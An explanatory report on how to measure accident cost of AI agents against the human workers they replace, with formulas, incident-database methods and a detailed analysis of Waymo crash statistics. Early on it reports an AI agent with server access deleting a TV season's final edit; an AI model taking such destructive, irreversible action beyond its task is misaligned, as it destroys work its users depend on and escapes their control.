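# The Accident Cost of AI Agents Compared with the Human Workers They Replace

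## What is the difference between gross and net accident cost?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as driving a car, editing files or sending payments, with little step-by-step human direction. Companies now give agents routine work that employees used to do. Both agents and employees make mistakes in this work, some of which cost money or injure people. Gross accident cost is the total cost of the accidents that agents cause. Net accident cost is that total minus what accidents would have cost if people had still done the work, so it is negative when people would have done more damage.

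In one case that made the news in October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, and the deletion erased months of work weeks before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

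The gross cost of the deletion would include the editors' wages for cutting the season again and whatever the producer and the broadcaster lost through the delay. To work out net cost, we also need the losses that people doing the same job would have caused, since people delete the wrong folder too. Those losses have to be averaged over a lot of work, because a human assistant might have looked after the server for twenty years without losing a file, or might have wiped it in the first week. Net accounting therefore counts the deletion in full, as gross accounting does, and then subtracts the losses that people would on average have caused across all the work that agents took over from them.

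### The terms

An accident is unintended harm that an agent causes by failing at a task someone gave it. This excludes misuse, such as a fraudster cloning a voice to steal money, which is counted separately. It also excludes misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The agent on the production server caused an accident if it wiped the season because it misread an instruction to free up disk space. If it was pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, the deletion was a case of misalignment, even though the empty folder would look the same.

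Vendors use the word "agent" loosely. Atherton and McGregor (2026) offer a usable test in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, the rulebook for a public archive of harms and near harms involving AI. They tell editors to use the label only when the evidence shows consequential action in several steps, through tools, permissions or delegated authority, and not to infer it from branding.

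The remaining terms are inputs to the calculation. Exposure is the amount of work over which errors are counted, such as miles driven or invoices processed. Severity is the average cost of an accident, including any cost to outsiders. The human baseline is the rate and cost of errors by the people the agent is compared with. Displaced work is the part of an agent's work that a person would otherwise have done.

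### The formulas and an example

Gross accident cost = agent tasks × agent error rate × agent severity

Net accident cost = gross accident cost − (displaced human tasks × human error rate × human severity)

The second formula subtracts human errors only for displaced tasks because agents also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do, and for that work there are no human errors to subtract.

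A hypothetical company handles a million invoices a year. Its clerks used to get 1% of them wrong. An agent now does all of the work and gets 0.6% wrong. Each error costs $200 to fix, whether a clerk or the agent made it.

| | Clerks | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.6% |
| Errors | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Cost per error | $200 | $200 |
| Accident cost | $2.0 million | $1.2 million |

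The gross accident cost is $1.2 million. The net accident cost is $1.2 million minus $2.0 million, or −$0.8 million. Both figures are correct, but quoting only one could make the agent sound like a liability or a bargain.

The net figure is less certain than the gross figure because it also depends on an estimate of the human baseline. If the clerks' true error rate had been 0.5%, their errors would have cost $1.0 million and the net accident cost would be plus $0.2 million, while the gross figure would be unchanged. Few companies probably measured their clerks' error rates carefully before replacing them. Even with good records, someone has to decide whether to use the average clerk, the best clerk, or a clerk whose work is checked by a colleague as the baseline.

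The example also assumes, for convenience, that the agent's errors cost the same on average as the clerks'. The agent makes 6,000 errors against the clerks' 10,000, so the saving would disappear if its errors cost about $333 each on average. If the agent sent a single mistaken payment of $800,000 on top of its ordinary errors, and the company never recovered the money, the net accident cost for the year would be zero. A sample of a few thousand invoices would probably give a decent estimate of the error rate and still contain no loss of that kind.

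### Supervision and prevention

Accidents are only part of what errors cost. Companies also pay to stop them. On the human side that means training, second signatures and audits. On the agent's side it means testing, backups, limits on what the agent can touch, and people who check its output. These costs belong in a separate term on each side:

Net cost with safeguards = (agent accident cost + agent supervision and prevention) − (human accident cost + human supervision and prevention)

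Keeping the term separate matters because a company can lower its accident cost by spending more on reviewers. In the invoice example, the agent's $0.8 million advantage works out to 80 cents an invoice, so it disappears if checking the agent's work costs that much more per invoice than checking the clerks' work did. At $40 an hour, 80 cents pays for 72 seconds of a reviewer's time.

The error rate and the supervision cost also have to describe the same arrangement. Suppose the agent gets 0.9% of invoices wrong and reviewers catch a third of those errors before any money moves, leaving the 0.6% in the table. Using the 0.6% without including the reviewers' wages understates the agent's cost. If the calculation instead charges $200 for each error at the 0.9% rate and then adds the reviewers' wages, it overstates the cost, because it includes 3,000 errors that never cost the company $200.

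The supervision term is hard to estimate in practice, but there are signs that it is not small in software. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45% named the capacity to review code as the single biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Half reported that the number of pull requests (code changes submitted for review before merging) per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in the finding, and these answers don't show how much money review costs. In the same survey, 47% reported that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code that those agents wrote, which makes review cheaper, at the risk that the reviewing agent misses the same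 mistakes as the agent that wrote the code.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) models a firm that assigns each task to a person or an AI agent, whichever costs less after adjusting for risk. The adjustment applies to both and covers reliability, compliance and reputation. The paper also divides the cost of an AI system into a one-off training cost and a running cost, so the training cost per deployment approaches zero as deployments increase. The cost per customer of preventing accidents probably falls in a similar way. A developer that spends $10 million on testing an agent spends $10 per customer if a million customers use it, whereas every new clerk needs training.

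But their model minimises only the organisation's own costs. It counts the losses of an injured pedestrian, or of a supplier who goes unpaid for two months, only to the extent that the firm pays for them through a fine, a lawsuit or lost business. An account of accident cost has to count those losses in full, and for some kinds of work they may be most of the total.

### What each figure can answer

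The gross figure is the total amount of harm to prevent or compensate. Suppose an engineer offers the invoice company a fix that would halve the agent's errors for $300,000 a year. The fix would save $600,000, so the company should buy it, whatever the clerks' old error rate was. That rate also doesn't affect how much money the company should set aside for the 6,000 errors it can expect next year. Insurers and courts mostly work with gross figures, since a claim concerns a loss that has happened.

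The net figure measures how replacing people changed the cost of accidents. The company's directors can't use the $1.2 million alone to decide whether to bring the clerks back, because the clerks would make $2.0 million of errors themselves. The same applies to a government considering a ban on agents in some line of work. A ban would remove the agents' accidents and restore the human ones, so its effect on safety is the difference between the two.

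People make mistakes when they use gross cost to answer a question about net cost, or the reverse. Knowing that an agent made 6,000 mistakes does not show that it made invoicing worse. If it makes fewer mistakes than the workers it replaced, that is still no reason to skip a cheap fix. The improvement may also be little comfort to a supplier whose payment went astray, and the net figure does not settle the moral question this raises.

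### How incident databases count

Most public information about AI accidents comes from databases that record individual harmful events. Their totals are gross figures because they don't subtract the human errors that no longer happen, though they count events rather than costs.

The AI Incident Database's editors apply a counterfactual test, but they apply it to one event at a time, which gives a very different result from a comparison of totals. Atherton and McGregor explain that an event does not qualify if the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. In the invoice example, if the clerks' errors fell on invoices at random, a clerk would also have got wrong about 60 of the 6,000 invoices that the agent got wrong. The other 5,940 errors pass the test, since those suppliers would have received the right money without the agent. But the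 agent also got right about 9,940 invoices that a clerk would have got wrong, and editors cannot log those because no error occurred. The difference between the two numbers is 4,000 errors, which at $200 each is the $0.8 million.

The database would hold almost none of these invoices. Its rules exclude ordinary friction and routine inconvenience, and it depends on publicly documented events. It also includes deliberate misuse, which is not an accident, and near harms that cost nothing, such as when a bystander cut the power to a robot in time. So the database counts some events that don't belong in gross accident cost and leaves out many that do. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without "a defensible exposure denominator" and an account of what the coverage misses.

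The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses news reports to monitor AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on the events it has tagged with AI concepts. Language models then sort these into incidents, where an AI system led directly or indirectly to harm; hazards, where it plausibly could have; and unrelated events. Because the monitor only receives events tagged with AI concepts, it leaves out mistakes that don't involve AI, such as a clerk paying the wrong supplier. The OECD acknowledges that its entries are probably only a subset of all AI incidents. The monitor may also count some events twice, because it gathers articles about an event for four days and may treat later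 coverage as a new event.

For example, the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Increases Engineer Workload and Software Defects in Japan* counts the results of a survey of 322 Japanese IT engineers as an incident. Of these engineers, 78.6% had encountered bugs or defects caused by AI-written code, and nearly 90% reported a heavier review load, often more than three extra hours a week. An IT recruitment company published the survey in April 2026 as a press release, PR Times' *Survey on Reviewer Burden for AI-Generated Code* (2026).

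The entry does not give the share of engineers who had met bugs in their colleagues' code, which must be close to 100% for people who review code for a living. The 78.6% figure is a share of engineers, not the error rate the formulas need, so an engineer who met one AI-made bug in a year counts the same as one who met fifty. The extra hours of review are more useful because they belong in the supervision term, but a net account would also need any hours that reviewers saved elsewhere. The AI Incident Database would have classified the survey as an "issue" rather than an incident, because its rules do so for studies that report a pattern without identifying particular events. The same survey can therefore count as an incident in one public database but not in the other.

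Better reporting forms would not close the gap unless they collected different information. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) drew up 29 criteria for the OECD from 88 they found in four existing systems. Severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster, is one of the seven mandatory criteria. A figure for the harm, in money, injuries or deaths, is optional. The closest thing to exposure is a field for breadth of deployment, from a pilot project to widespread use. No field records how many tasks the system had performed or how often people fail at the same task. This is reasonable because the framework is meant to help governments learn from harm elsewhere and prevent its recurrence, and a good description of the failure is more useful for that than an accident rate.

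Road safety has done more to measure exposure than most fields, but even there the official US count of automated-driving crashes is not adjusted for it. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, collects reports of certain crashes from named manufacturers and operators under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. These companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA therefore cautions that its counts, which in one release ran to 15 May 2026, are unadjusted, and that an operator with more crashes may simply have driven many more miles. Aviation shows how much the denominator matters. Its fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to a figure that the AI Incident Database cites as a model for its own work. In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, was using the crash data to compare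 highly automated vehicles with human drivers, and it urged NHTSA to require standardised reports of miles travelled. Until NHTSA does so, anyone who wants a crash rate for driverless cars has to get the miles from another source, usually the companies that operate them.

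## Do driverless cars crash less often than human drivers?

Waymo's driverless taxis crash much less often on city streets than human drivers do. Whether its competitors' cars do too is mostly unknown, because those companies publish little about how far they drive. Waymo carries passengers in several US cities with nobody in the driver's seat, and its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 180 crashes with injuries over that distance, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance in the same areas. That is a net reduction of about 840 crashes with injuries.

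Both numbers depend on some careful matching of records, and without it the same cars can look more dangerous than people.

### How to make the counts comparable

Driverless-car companies have reported many collisions too minor for human drivers to have to report. Until June 2025, NHTSA's reporting order covered any physical contact with a driverless car, so a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot went into the database. Statistics on human drivers come mainly from police records, and drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, though the threshold varies by state. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches.

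Waymo avoids this problem by comparing only the more serious crashes, such as those that injured someone or set off an airbag, because both sets of records identify them fairly well. The raw count is also hard to compare over time. The June 2025 change introduced a damage threshold for companies, so a fall in their reports after that date could come from the new rule alone.

Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. NHTSA estimates that about 60% of damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, whereas a driverless car's sensors record the impact and its operator is legally required to report it. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate by 47%, because the estimate implies 100 injury crashes for every 68 that police record. This national estimate may not fit San Francisco, where drivers may report more or fewer of their crashes than drivers elsewhere. Even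 without the correction, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is lower than the human rate, which would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77.

Crash rates also vary by location. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate at 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a company measured against a single national benchmark could look safer just by driving more in Phoenix. For its comparison, Waymo uses crash and mileage records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It can't match every driving condition. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, for example, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because public mileage data are annual averages.

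A less obvious error is to count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for driverless cars. If two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles. If a driverless car drives 100 miles and then hits a car outside its fleet, it has had one crash in 100 miles, because the company's mileage doesn't include the other car's. The driverless car looks twice as dangerous, even though it drove as far as each human driver and had the same number of collisions.

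Waymo avoids this problem by counting crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and a company's fleet crash rate should be compared with the 3.3.

### Waymo's own figures

With these adjustments, Waymo reports the following rates for its driverless miles through June 2026. They include every crash in which a moving or stopped Waymo made contact with something, regardless of fault. They exclude legally parked Waymos, just as police data exclude other legally parked cars.

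| Crashed vehicles per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the car being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo had about 3, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same mileage. By the standard calculation for rare events, a count of 3 is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 9, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, the same calculation gives a range of 79% to 85%, before accounting for uncertainty in the human rate.

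Waymo's advantage varies a lot by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, in which even a carefully driven car can be hit from behind. Waymo's cars had 88 of these against an expected 169, and they make up nearly half of all its injury crashes.

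The difference from human drivers also varies by city, from 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco to 65% fewer in Los Angeles. The total number of crashes in Los Angeles can mislead because Waymo's mileage there has grown quickly. According to KFI AM 640's *Robotaxi Accidents Rise In L.A., Data Show Safer Driving* (2026), Waymo reported 219 crashes there in 2025 and another 186 in 2026 by early October. The company's total driverless mileage in the city rose from about 5 million miles at the end of 2024 to 67 million by June 2026.

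### The IIHS study

Waymo has a stake in these results, although its researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. The best independent check is *Rise of the machines*, a 2026 study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger took the crash reports that all driverless-car companies sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and tried to identify those that police would have recorded if a person had been driving.

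The researchers first removed duplicate reports, since companies often filed several updates on one crash, and a car's owner and its operator sometimes both filed. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads or with a person driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They read the description of each of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company branding, and they kept the crash if the answer was yes or maybe.

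| What remained | Number |
|---|---|
| Records in the database | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation driving | 736 |
| Crashes a person would, or might, have reported | 159 |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo vehicles | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver in the Waymo | 64 |

Only 22% of the 736 crashes were clearly or possibly worth reporting, and counting only those reverses the result for Waymo. Its cars had 372 of the 736 crashes while operating without a driver, over about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, counted per vehicle and excluding freeways. Waymo's rate is 83% higher than the human rate if all 372 crashes are counted. Counting only the 64 that someone might have reported, its rate is 1.28 per million miles, which is 68%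 lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75% lower).

The obvious weakness is that the researchers had to judge each crash from the company's own description, often with parts blacked out. As a check, they looked for mentions of police involvement, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that they included too many crashes rather than too few. That seems a little generous, because these percentages imply about 180 crashes with some police involvement, and they kept 159. Still, their judgement would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion, because Waymo would have needed about 200 reportable crashes, instead of 64, to match the human rate.

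The mileage also comes from Waymo, which would have had to overstate it more than threefold for its true crash rate to be as high as that of human drivers.

#### San Francisco and Austin

The results vary by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and 3% higher according to the paper, a difference that seems to be due to rounding.

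The Austin result is almost meaningless because it is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. One fewer crash would have put Waymo's crash rate there 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in the city, and it reports an injury crash rate 84% below that of human drivers.

The San Francisco figure deserves more attention because it is based on 25 crashes. The most likely explanation is that Waymo was driving mainly in the city itself, while the human rate covered the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is based on the streets its cars use. Even without the correction for unreported crashes, its rate of injury crashes is about three and a half times the human rate in the IIHS study. Some of that gap could also come from errors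 in the public mileage data, which jumped in 2024 for reasons the researchers could not explain.

Two careful teams therefore disagree widely about how often people crash in San Francisco. Their disagreement affects how large Waymo's advantage is more than whether it has one. In the IIHS data, Waymo's injury-crash rate there was still 76% below the human rate. The Phoenix comparison may err in the other direction, because Arizona drivers have to report crashes with as little as $300 of damage, which adds minor crashes to the human count.

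#### Who caused the crashes

Teoh and colleagues judged that a Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of Waymo's 64 crashes. In two-vehicle collisions, Waymos hit the car in front twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times. That rate was 40% lower than for human-driven cars, but the confidence interval just includes no difference.

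If accident cost means harm that the agent causes, most of these 64 crashes shouldn't count. Many human drivers' crashes shouldn't either, because police files include drivers who were hit while stopped at a red light. US crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so if one driver is mainly at fault in each, people cause a little over half of the crashes they are in, or roughly 2.3 per million miles in these cities. The equivalent rate for Waymo is 0.2. By this rough estimate, Waymo's cars cause about 90% fewer crashes per mile, though the judgements about blame again rely on descriptions that Waymo wrote.

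### Insurance claims

Insurers collect data on blame, and their records don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Swiss Re, a large reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, in which other people seek money for damage or injury. Over 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars led to no bodily injury claims and 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have.

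A later study covered 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment, Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. So newer vehicles explain only a little of the difference.

These results fit the rough estimate for crashes that the Waymo caused. They are closer to accident cost than a crash count is, because a claim is a demand for money, but they measure how often people claimed, not how much insurers paid. Waymo collaborated on the studies, which makes them less independent than the IIHS study.

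### What the crash rates leave out

Critics' most important objection to Waymo's record is that the company hasn't driven far enough to show how it affects road deaths. US roads had 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to figures quoted in Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, too few to tell good driving from luck. If Waymo's true death rate were half the national rate, the company would need to drive roughly 1.3 billion miles before its record was likely to show the difference.

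Waymo accepts this and does not publish a separate death rate. It cites its figures for serious injury or death, and a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulation, its software avoided 100% of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A company's simulation of crashes in one suburb isn't strong evidence. The figures for serious injuries are better evidence, but a system could prevent many of those injuries and still have a rare failure that kills people.

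The comparison also leaves out freeways. A critic interviewed by Northeastern Global News (2025) objected that Waymo's miles came from heavily restricted areas and that the company had only just begun to use highways, where many deaths and injuries happen. He called it "a leap" to conclude that the cars are safer than humans. Waymo and IIHS removed freeways from the human data too, so the comparison is fair for ordinary streets, but it doesn't apply to freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the study areas took place. Snow is another gap, since the cities in Waymo's data get very little of it.

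Waymo's injury-crash rate is lower partly because driverless taxis often have nobody inside. An empty car has no one in it to injure, so it will have fewer injury crashes than an occupied one even if it drives no better. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty when they crashed, and 81% of those crashes did only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was in the car. Counting injuries of unknown severity on both sides, Waymo's injury-crash rate was 75% below the human rate. It would have been about 66% below if every Waymo had been occupied and injuries had been as common as in the occupied ones.

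Waymo's main reply is that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes. That is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain the result. Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to injury is a real benefit unless robotaxis also add traffic, which they may well do. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported a finding that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars, and a crash rate per mile doesn't measure whether those miles were needed.

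Waymo's cars also get help from remote workers, who can provide information when the software can't interpret a situation. The crash rate therefore describes the car and its helpers together, and the helpers' wages belong in the supervision term. Some of these workers are overseas. Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026) quotes US Senator Ed Markey's warning that hostile actors could take over the operation and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. Such an attack would be misuse rather than an accident. Waymo replies that the software does the driving, that an outside audit found its remote programme in line with industry practice, and that remote help has helped it grow safely.

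Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, raised several other problems in *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), a podcast episode from the Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group. One is that the software keeps changing, so an old version's safety record may be a poor guide to the new one's. Waymo pools the data from all its versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group. However, most of the miles are recent, and the IIHS data show no deterioration up to 2024, when Waymo had 1.18 reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 1.75 the year before. This is some evidence that gradual changes haven't made the cars less safe, but a bad update still could, and the results could differ in a new city.

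Koopman also argues that driverless cars can endanger other people by stopping or braking for no good reason. If another driver hits the Waymo, that counts as a Waymo crash, but not if two cars behind it hit each other without touching it. The same is true of human drivers in police data, though a person is presumably less likely to stop in the road because of confusion about a traffic cone. Nobody seems to have measured how many crashes driverless cars cause this way.

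Waymo's published figures through June 2026 include crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. Critics object that the company's statistics exclude them, according to the notes for the Center for Auto Safety's *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026), but that criticism is out of date or mistaken. The figures list 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65 expected. Independent evidence is thin. The IIHS study found only one reportable pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes. The cyclist crash rate was 19% above the human rate, but the confidence interval ranged from 62% lower to more than three times as high.

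### Claims that driverless cars are worse

Some people dispute that driverless cars crash less often. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, has argued that they crash more often per mile than human drivers. The result depends heavily on which crashes are counted and which human crash rate is used for comparison.

The IIHS data show how much these choices matter. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes, including scratches, gives a rate of 7.4 per million miles. National police data give 1.9 crashes per million miles, which makes Waymo appear four times as dangerous as people. This comparison is an illustration, not Cummings's own calculation, and it mismatches both units and definitions. Correcting the units by counting crashed vehicles on the human side lowers the ratio to a little over two, and using the human rate for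 the same cities lowers it to 1.8. Correcting the definitions by removing the Waymo crashes that nobody would have reported then lowers it to about 0.3.

In August 2026 the Center for Auto Safety (2026) released a podcast episode titled "Waymo is 5.5 times worse than a human driver". In the episode notes, the Center describes this as a data-based comparison with similar human-driven cars but includes no calculation. We can still test whether any version of the claim could be true.

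Waymo's driverless cars can't be having ordinary crashes at 5.5 times the human rate. At that rate, they would have had about 1,100 police-reportable crashes by the end of 2024, but NHTSA's database held only 977 separate incidents of any kind up to then, from all companies together. The claim can't be true of injury crashes either, unless Waymo has concealed thousands of them. That rate would mean about 5,600 injury crashes by June 2026, and Waymo reports about 180.

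Deaths are harder to rule out, and the notes do link to an IIHS table of driver death rates by make and model. On the surface streets in the IIHS study, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage through June 2026, and a rate 5.5 times higher would mean 33. Waymo's figures include about three crashes that caused serious injury or death. The company leaves out cases where it could not get a police report in time, but the press would almost certainly have reported 30 missing fatal crashes. Three crashes would be 5.5 times the human rate only if the human baseline were less than a tenth of the average, perhaps because Waymo was compared with the safest new cars. Even then, one crash more or less would change the ratio by a third.

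A report from Hunter College and Open Plans, a New York advocacy group, has a similar problem. It found that Waymos are more dangerous than the city's human-driven cabs (Newsradio 600 KOGO, *Study Shows Robo Taxis Are More Dangerous In NYC*, 2026). But Miller (*Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, 2026) points out that a single collision in San Francisco in January 2025 makes up a third of the statistical case. A person driving a Tesla at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light and killed someone in one of them. The victim's car then bumped an empty Waymo that was waiting at the light.

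Waymo's own method would also count that collision, because it includes crashes regardless of fault. Including such crashes has little effect on the comparison when there are hundreds of injury crashes, since human drivers also get hit while waiting at lights, but in a sample of about three, counting that one collision determines the result.

### Tesla, Zoox and others

Waymo's record is weak evidence about other companies' cars. *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (DSHR's Blog, February 2026) quoted an estimate from the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were crashing four times as often as humans, after five more crashes in a month. These cars had safety monitors on board, who presumably prevented some crashes, so the software alone might do worse. But the estimate is hard to interpret without knowing how it treats minor bumps. Waymo's crash rate was 1.8 times the human rate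 when trivial incidents were counted, and excluding them cut it by a factor of almost six. Tesla's cars could turn out to be better than human drivers if their count needs a similar correction, but they are probably much worse if the human rate already allows for unreported scrapes.

Crash counts are available for Zoox, another robotaxi company, but mileage is not. The IIHS researchers found 53 Zoox crashes up to the end of 2024 and judged 10 of them possibly reportable. By August 2026, 123 collisions had been logged in autonomous mode, according to the Center for Auto Safety.

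Cruise, which General Motors owned, had 141 crashes in the study, and 35% of them were possibly reportable, about twice Waymo's share. This suggests that Cruise's crashes were more serious on average, but the study lacks the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, and they caution that it may not apply to other companies, or to Waymo in places where it has yet to drive.

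## Which human should a machine be compared with?

The crash rates in the previous section compare Waymo's cars with all drivers in the same cities, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* accepts those rates but argues that the average driver is too low a standard. The dispute turned to a specific crash in January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child near a school and the company replied that a fully attentive person would have hit her harder.

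### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo turned into 24th Street in Santa Monica, California, having just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. A 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly in front of it, passing behind a Chevrolet Suburban and into the Waymo's path. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. These details come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

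According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the girl. The company's computer model estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so if the estimate is right, the human driver would have hit her with at least 5.4 times as much energy (14² / 6² ≈ 5.4).

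### How the attentive-driver model works

Waymo calls its model NIEON, for a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* described the model's two parts in 2022. The first estimates when a person would react. Waymo fitted it to recordings of ordinary driving, and it measures reaction time from when events violate what the driver expected. The modeled driver reacts quickly when a car ahead suddenly brakes hard, and more slowly when a danger develops gradually.

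The second part estimates what the driver would do. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a simulated driver who brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum. The simulated driver can also swerve. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), Waymo simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, then uses whichever turns out best. A real driver would have to choose without knowing the results. The researchers, all from Waymo, acknowledge that nobody drives this well, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

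The NIEON model driver is a demanding standard for reactions. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared it with Waymo's software in 16 simulated conflicts based on real fatal crashes. The model driver avoided 10 of the collisions (62.5%) and the software avoided 12 (75%). The model driver removed 84% of the serious-injury risk and the software removed 93%, so the risk remaining with the software was less than half as large (7% compared with 16%). However, the difference in collisions avoided was only two simulated crashes.

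But the model covers only what happens after a danger appears, so in the Santa Monica case it gives the human driver the same speed and position as the Waymo when the girl came into view. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict and responding to one, and they test only the response.

### Would a careful driver have slowed down first?

Phil Koopman, a safety engineer who also criticised Waymo's crash statistics, thinks the comparison leaves out the most important part of careful driving. Koopman (2026) argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful and competent person would have responded to the school, the time of day and the children nearby before any child stepped out. He also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*) that such a driver might have taken a different route.

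Koopman relied on an early official description in which the SUV that hid the girl was one of several double-parked vehicles. The NTSB later reported that the SUV was in a queue for the stop sign. This hardly weakens his argument, since a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time is also a good reason to expect children in the road.

Waymo's own numbers allow a rough test of how much the approach speed mattered. Over a given distance, hard braking reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo's braking reduced it by 17² − 6², or 253. The model driver's reduced it by only 17² − 14², or 93, because that driver started braking later. At a typical rate for a hard stop on a dry road, the delay is about a quarter of a second.

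The table applies the same braking and delay to other approach speeds, assuming that the girl appeared when the car was at the same spot and that she was still in its path when it arrived.

| Speed before the girl appeared | Impact speed, attentive driver | Impact speed, Waymo's reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 25 mph | 19 mph |
| 20 mph | 18 mph | 12 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph | 6 mph |
| 15 mph | 11 mph | stops in time |
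| 12 mph | 2 mph | stops in time |

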